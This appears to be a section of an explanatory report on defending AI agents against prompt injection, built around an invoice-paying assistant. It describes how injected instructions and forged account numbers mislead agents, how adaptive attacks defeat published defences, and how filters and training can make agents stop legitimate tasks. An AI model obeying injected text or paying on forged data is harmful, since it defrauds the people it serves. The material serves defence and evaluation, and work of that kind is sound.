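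Models that did well in the clean environment often lost the most. The five best fell from an average of 92.9% to 46.3%, while the five weakest lost about half as many percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 92.5% of the clean tasks but only 29.5% of the tasks with all the hazards. Even with four attempts at each of the latter, it completed only 44.0% at least once. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in the clean environment, at 90.8%, but first with all the hazards, at 72.5%.

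The results also depend on where Lia and Dipta put the text. Injected instructions made the agents fail 3.6% of the tasks they had previously completed when the text was in an email, and 24.3% when it was in a text message. A test that used only emails would therefore make injections look far less harmful than one that used text messages. For the authority hazard, the figure was about 46% in both places.

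## Judging whether a safeguard works

Some attacks succeed against even the most resistant models, so the invoice company needs safeguards around its assistant and has to judge each one before relying on it. Avizienis and colleagues describe four ways to make a system dependable. Fault prevention stops faults from arising or getting into the system. Fault tolerance keeps the service correct when faults are present. Fault removal reduces their number and severity, and fault forecasting estimates how many remain and what harm they are likely to do.

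The table applies these means to the main safeguards for agents. Its last two columns cover the two versions of the fraud, because a safeguard that works against one may do nothing about the other.

| Safeguard | Means | If the invoice contains an instruction | If only the account number is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering inputs | Prevention | Helps if the filter recognises it | No help |
| Training the model to resist injection | Removal | Makes the model less likely to obey | Little or no help |
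| Separating control from untrusted data | Prevention | Stops the invoice from adding steps | Helps only with a rule about where account numbers may come from |
| Limiting privileges | Tolerance | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Checking each action against its evidence | Tolerance | Often blocks the payment | Helps only if there is independent evidence |
| Verifying agents' identity | Prevention | Stops impostors, but not a genuine agent that passes the instruction on | No help |
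| Testing with adaptive attacks | Forecasting | Estimates how often attacks succeed | Does the same if the test includes false data |

Some of these placements depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A filter prevents a fault by keeping a hostile email from reaching the model, but the email has already reached the company, so one could also say the filter helps the assistant tolerate the fault.

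Jing and colleagues organise safeguards by boundary instead, such as the one between an agent and its tools, and assign each failure to the first boundary where isolation fails. They warn that if an agent can't reliably tell instructions from data, later safeguards are weaker. This is true of safeguards that rely on the model's own judgement, but a check against the finance department's list of bank details works equally well however badly the invoice has misled the model.

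### Limiting privileges and verifying identity

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions in the untrusted content, look up private data and send it to the attacker. EchoLeak worked this way. Meta's "Rule of Two" applies this idea by limiting an agent to at most two of the three properties in one session unless a person approves.

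Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, who said both ideas help reduce the damage but are not complete defences. Researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the properties. The invoice fraud could also work with two, since an assistant that reads outside invoices and sends payments could pay the fraudster without access to private data. The company would do better to allow payments only to accounts on the finance department's list.

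A badly chosen limit can help the attacker. According to Fogel, lists of approved commands made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. A limit therefore has to cover the details of an action as well as its type, and the agent must not be able to change the limit.

Fogel also recommends short-lived credentials and cryptographic attestation, which proves which program took an action. These measures would stop a stranger from posing as the company's mail agent. But they wouldn't stop the genuine mail agent from passing on the fraudster's account number, and its signature might even make the payment agent more likely to accept the number. Attestation is more useful after a failure, when an investigator needs to know which agent sent which message.

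### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) builds on Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains how it works. For the invoice assistant, the steps would be:

1. A planning model receives the manager's request, but no emails, attachments or tool results.
2. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the month's invoices, extracts the amount and account number from each, looks up the approval and, if the amounts agree, pays.
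3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
4. When the program needs a value from an invoice, a second model reads the text. This quarantined model has no tools and can't send instructions to the planning model.
5. The interpreter stores the value with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
6. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it.

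If the interpreter works correctly, a line in the invoice can't add a second payment, because the program was complete before any model read the invoice. The line can still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number. CaMeL adds the tags and policies to protect against this, which Willison's original idea doesn't do.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such designs, proves a property called noninterference for its own version of them. If two runs differ only in their untrusted data, every value that tests as trusted is the same in both. In the paper's example, a program sends an email to an address taken from an untrusted message. The policy requires a trusted subject and body, and an injection can't change either. The address is still labeled untrusted, but the policy lets the program send the email anyway.

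The guarantee therefore covers where a value came from, not whether it is true. If the company's policy accepts account numbers from invoices, CaMeL will pay the fraudster. If the policy accepts only numbers from the finance department's list, CaMeL will block that payment, but it will also delay payment to a genuine supplier who has changed banks.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) independently measured how CaMeL affects task completion, using two small models on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo. Without an attack, Qwen3-4B completed 56 tasks with CaMeL and 60 without it, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 40 with it and 39 without. Under five fixed attacks, CaMeL lowered the average attack success rate against Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 1.7%, but also lowered the model's user task completion rate from 44.5% to 37.1%.

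The paper doesn't explain the remaining 1.7%. Some of these attacks may have changed a value in a call the program would have made anyway. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, predicts that its performance penalty will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

Better models won't help with every task, though. If the manager says "do what Alice asked in her email", nobody can write the full program before reading the email. CaMeL suits the monthly invoices better because the steps are the same each time.

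### ARGUS: checking the evidence for each action

ARGUS lets the agent read first and decide as it goes, then audits each action that would change something outside the agent. Weng and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. ARGUS starts a graph with the system prompt and the user's request, both of which it treats as benign. It also derives three rules from the request that limit what the task may involve.
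2. Whenever the agent reads something, ARGUS adds it to the graph and links it to the action that fetched it.
3. A language model divides the new text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. If a bill refers to a "compliance policy", for example, the passage is anomalous unless the agent has already found such a policy in a reliable source.
4. When the agent proposes a payment, another model traces the amount, the recipient and any other details back to the passages that support them. A detail with no support counts as anomalous.
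5. If any detail rests on an anomalous passage, a third check asks whether the benign passages alone would support it.
6. A last check compares the whole action with the three rules. ARGUS either releases the payment or blocks it and tells the agent what to verify before trying again.

ARGUS keeps anomalous passages in the graph because deleting them made the agent complete fewer tasks in early tests. Many of these passages are harmless if no action relies on them.

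On AgentLure, ARGUS lowered the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 92.5% to 87.5% with ARGUS, a difference of two tasks out of 40. Under attack, task completion fell from 38.4% to 34.1%, so ARGUS protected the company from the attacker but didn't help users get their work done. It also used 24% more tokens.

Unlike CaMeL, ARGUS can handle the request about Alice's email, because it lets the email serve as evidence for an action. But ARGUS offers no formal guarantee, since language models make the judgements. Most of its protection comes from the labelling in the third step. When Weng and colleagues removed that step, the attack success rate rose to 25.0%, close to the rate with no safeguard.

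In another test, the people who had built the benchmark received ARGUS's prompts, its rules and a record of why it had blocked each attack, and rewrote their texts to get past it. The attack success rate rose only to 5.9%. However, they had to finalize each text before its single scored run, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with hundreds of attempts. The success rate rose most for attacks through messages from other agents, from 2.5% to 15.0%, probably because such messages normally contain claims about what someone else has approved.

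One successful attack used a forged invoice. The fraudulent account number was the only one the agent had seen, so the evidence for the payment was consistent, and ARGUS released the payment. Weng and colleagues regard this as a problem with the data that auditing actions alone can't solve. They suggest signed records, checks on who issued a document and comparisons between records.

### Testing defences with adaptive attacks

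Developers usually test a defence on a fixed set of attacks, most of which weren't designed to defeat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

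Smaller tests had produced similar results. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, with attack success rates consistently above 50%. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) also note in *PIArena* that many defences first reported as effective later proved much less robust.

The new rates are best read as a measure of whether a defence would survive a determined attacker, and most of the twelve would not. They don't mean that nine in ten hostile emails will succeed, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who spends considerable resources improving his attack. The fraudster can't easily watch the invoice assistant reject his text and try again several hundred times. But if the company bought its assistant from a vendor, he may be able to buy a copy and practise on that.

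Later defences have done better against some of the same attack methods. He et al. used two automated searches that revise an attack after each failure. One of them, from *The Attacker Moves Second*, could make up to 248 attempts on each of 40 AgentDojo cases. The table gives the share of cases in which that search succeeded, including against PIPETTE, the training method He et al. propose.

| Model | No added training | Earlier training method | PIPETTE |
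|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | Not applicable | 10.0% |

SecOPD illustrates how misleading tests with fixed attacks can be. Fixed attacks succeeded against it only 0.5% of the time on average, compared with 30.0% for the search. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because He and colleagues chose 40 vulnerable cases for the search and used a broader set of 420 for the fixed attacks. Still, a buyer who saw only the fixed-attack results would have had little reason to prefer PIPETTE, which scored almost the same on them.

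PIPETTE's results are based on attacks written by a model with only 4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues accept that attacks might succeed more often with a larger budget. The 10.0% for GPT-OSS-20B is four cases out of 40, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 23%.

### More attacks, but not a better defence

A developer can train a model to resist injection by collecting attacks that work on it and rewarding it for completing the user's task despite them. He et al. tested whether a larger collection produces a more robust model, using two earlier programs that generate attacks, RL-Hammer and PISmith.

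Both programs attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of them and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. After collecting the attacks, He and colleagues trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on the 40 vulnerable cases, using three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen. Under the worst of the three, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked in 19 cases, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

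They attribute this to repetition in the larger collection. A program that earns a reward for every success tends to find one trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and use it everywhere. Both programs also encourage variety, but they measure it in ways that rewording a trick can satisfy. The trained model may therefore learn to resist thousands of versions of the same trick while remaining vulnerable to others.

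The difference between 19 and 11 looks large, but 40 cases are few. For an observed share *p* of *n* cases, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 63% for 19 out of 40, and from about 16% to 43% for 11 out of 40. The intervals overlap, so the true rates could be the same, but the overlap doesn't show that they are. Comparing the intervals also leaves out the useful information that both copies faced the same 40 cases, and that some cases are harder than others for any model.

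A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the cases where the two copies had different outcomes. Let *b* be the number of cases where only PISmith's copy was hijacked, and *c* the number where only RL-Hammer's was. The totals give *b* − *c* = 8. If the training made no difference, each of these cases would be equally likely to count toward *b* or *c*.

If PISmith's copy failed in all 11 of the cases where the other failed, plus eight more, then *b* = 8 and *c* = 0, and a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance with probability 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.8%. If the two copies failed in entirely different cases, then *b* = 19 and *c* = 11, and the probability is about 20%. The same totals could be strong or weak evidence, depending on which cases failed.

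A fair test would also compare the copies under the same attack. The figures 19 and 11 are each copy's worst result, so they may come from different attacks. The test would also repeat the training, because a second copy trained on the same collection might do better or worse by chance.

The other three comparisons were much closer. When He and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in the same way, PISmith's copy failed in 11 cases and RL-Hammer's in 10. With a simpler training method, in which the model imitates correct actions, PISmith's copy failed in 8 cases and RL-Hammer's in 6 for Llama, and in 5 and 6 respectively for Qwen. The study is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

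To fix the repetition, PIPETTE sorts successful attacks into strategies and rewards new ones. With the original training method, Qwen3-4B's worst result fell to eight hijacked cases out of 40. But PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, at 8,299 attacks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of size. He and colleagues used another language model to judge how new each strategy was, and they haven't compared its judgements with people's.

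Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that a company choosing an agent ask the vendor how many distinct techniques its tests covered, how the agent did against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often the agent still finished its work. The company can't work out any of this from the number of successful attacks the vendor collected.

### When the safeguard causes the failure

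A safeguard can stop an attack and also keep the agent from finishing the user's task. He et al. found an extreme example when they put the classifier Prompt Guard in front of Qwen3-4B. Under an attack that imitates the format of a conversation, the filter cut the attacker's success rate from 46.19% to 0.24%, but it also cut the share of users' tasks that the agent finished from 31.90% to 16.19%.

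When the filter detects an injection, it discards the whole document or tool result, including the parts the agent needs. With the invoice assistant, anyone able to add a suspicious line to a supplier's invoice could block its payment, so the filter would replace an integrity failure with an availability failure.

The test without attacks does not reveal this problem, because the filter rarely had anything to discard. The agent completed 63.9% of its tasks in that test with Prompt Guard, slightly more than without it. The table compares several safeguards on Qwen3-4B, with attack results averaged over five fixed attacks.

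| Safeguard | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text as data) | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| Prompt Guard (filters inputs) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (filters inputs) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON (compares a second run) | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
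| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

PIGuard looks far better than sandwiching if judged only by attack success, but users would get much more work done with sandwiching. The better choice depends on how much harm an attack could cause. For an assistant that can move money, stopping too often is probably better than stopping too rarely, while more risk might be reasonable for one that summarises news.

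MELON has the same problem more severely on AgentLure. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked, and treats similar tool calls in both runs as a sign that outside text is controlling the agent. In tests by Weng and colleagues, MELON had a lower attack success rate than ARGUS (1.6% compared with 3.8%), but the agent completed only 65.0% of its tasks without an attack and 10.9% under attack. When a task depends on an email, MELON can mistake proper use of the email for an injection.

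Training can also make a model too cautious. If the reward depends only on the final result, a model that stops halfway gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker, so it doesn't learn which part of its behaviour was wrong. With the simpler training method on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate on clean tasks fell from 40.2% to 15.5%.

PIPETTE gives more specific feedback by scoring each word of the agent's output during training. It rewards words that would be more likely if the agent had been told to ignore the injection than if it had been told to obey it. It also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. That check allows outside text to supply information for the task, so it wouldn't flag an ordinary-looking account number on an invoice.

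PIPETTE's lead in the table calls for some caution because its developers ran the comparison and used a small model. The differences in the last column are also small. PIPETTE's agent completed 63 of the 97 clean tasks, and the unprotected agent completed 60. The table also provides little evidence about adaptive attacks, since He and colleagues used only fixed attacks in this comparison.

### Containment and guarantees by design

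Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI, like the UK's NCSC, publicly doubts that prompt injection can ever be fully fixed, and that most specialists now think it can be contained but not solved. Fogel also recommends containment. *The Attacker Moves Second* supports this view by showing that a defence can look almost perfect until somebody studies it.

Supporters of guarantees by design reply that the model doesn't have to be reliable. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) calls CaMeL the first architectural defence with formal guarantees against prompt injection. Unlike a filter, CaMeL doesn't have to recognise each new attack, because its program stays the same whatever the invoice contains. Even an attacker who knows CaMeL well can't add a payment to that program by rewording the attack. He would have to find a bug in the interpreter or a gap in the policies, which programmers can fix as they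 would in other software.

These guarantees have limits that their designers accept. *Prompt Injection 2.0* notes that CaMeL can still leak information indirectly through side channels, such as the number of times a program repeats a step. Damianakis and Psounis add that even the strongest designs protect only the flow of control and data, leaving the model itself as easy to confuse as before.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what people mean by "solved". The NCSC's claim is about the model, while CaMeL's guarantee is about the system around it. Both can be true, because the quarantined model can still obey the fraudster even when the system limits what happens next. In this sense, CaMeL is a strict form of containment. For some tasks, it lets a company rule out certain failures rather than just make them less likely. For example, it can prevent text in an invoice from adding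 a payment.

In practice, much depends on how many useful tasks have steps and trusted sources that someone can specify in advance. A company can specify them for paying approved invoices to listed accounts, but not for dealing with whatever arrives in a manager's inbox. For the inbox, it would have to rely on a system like ARGUS, whose judgements can be wrong, or have a person approve important actions.
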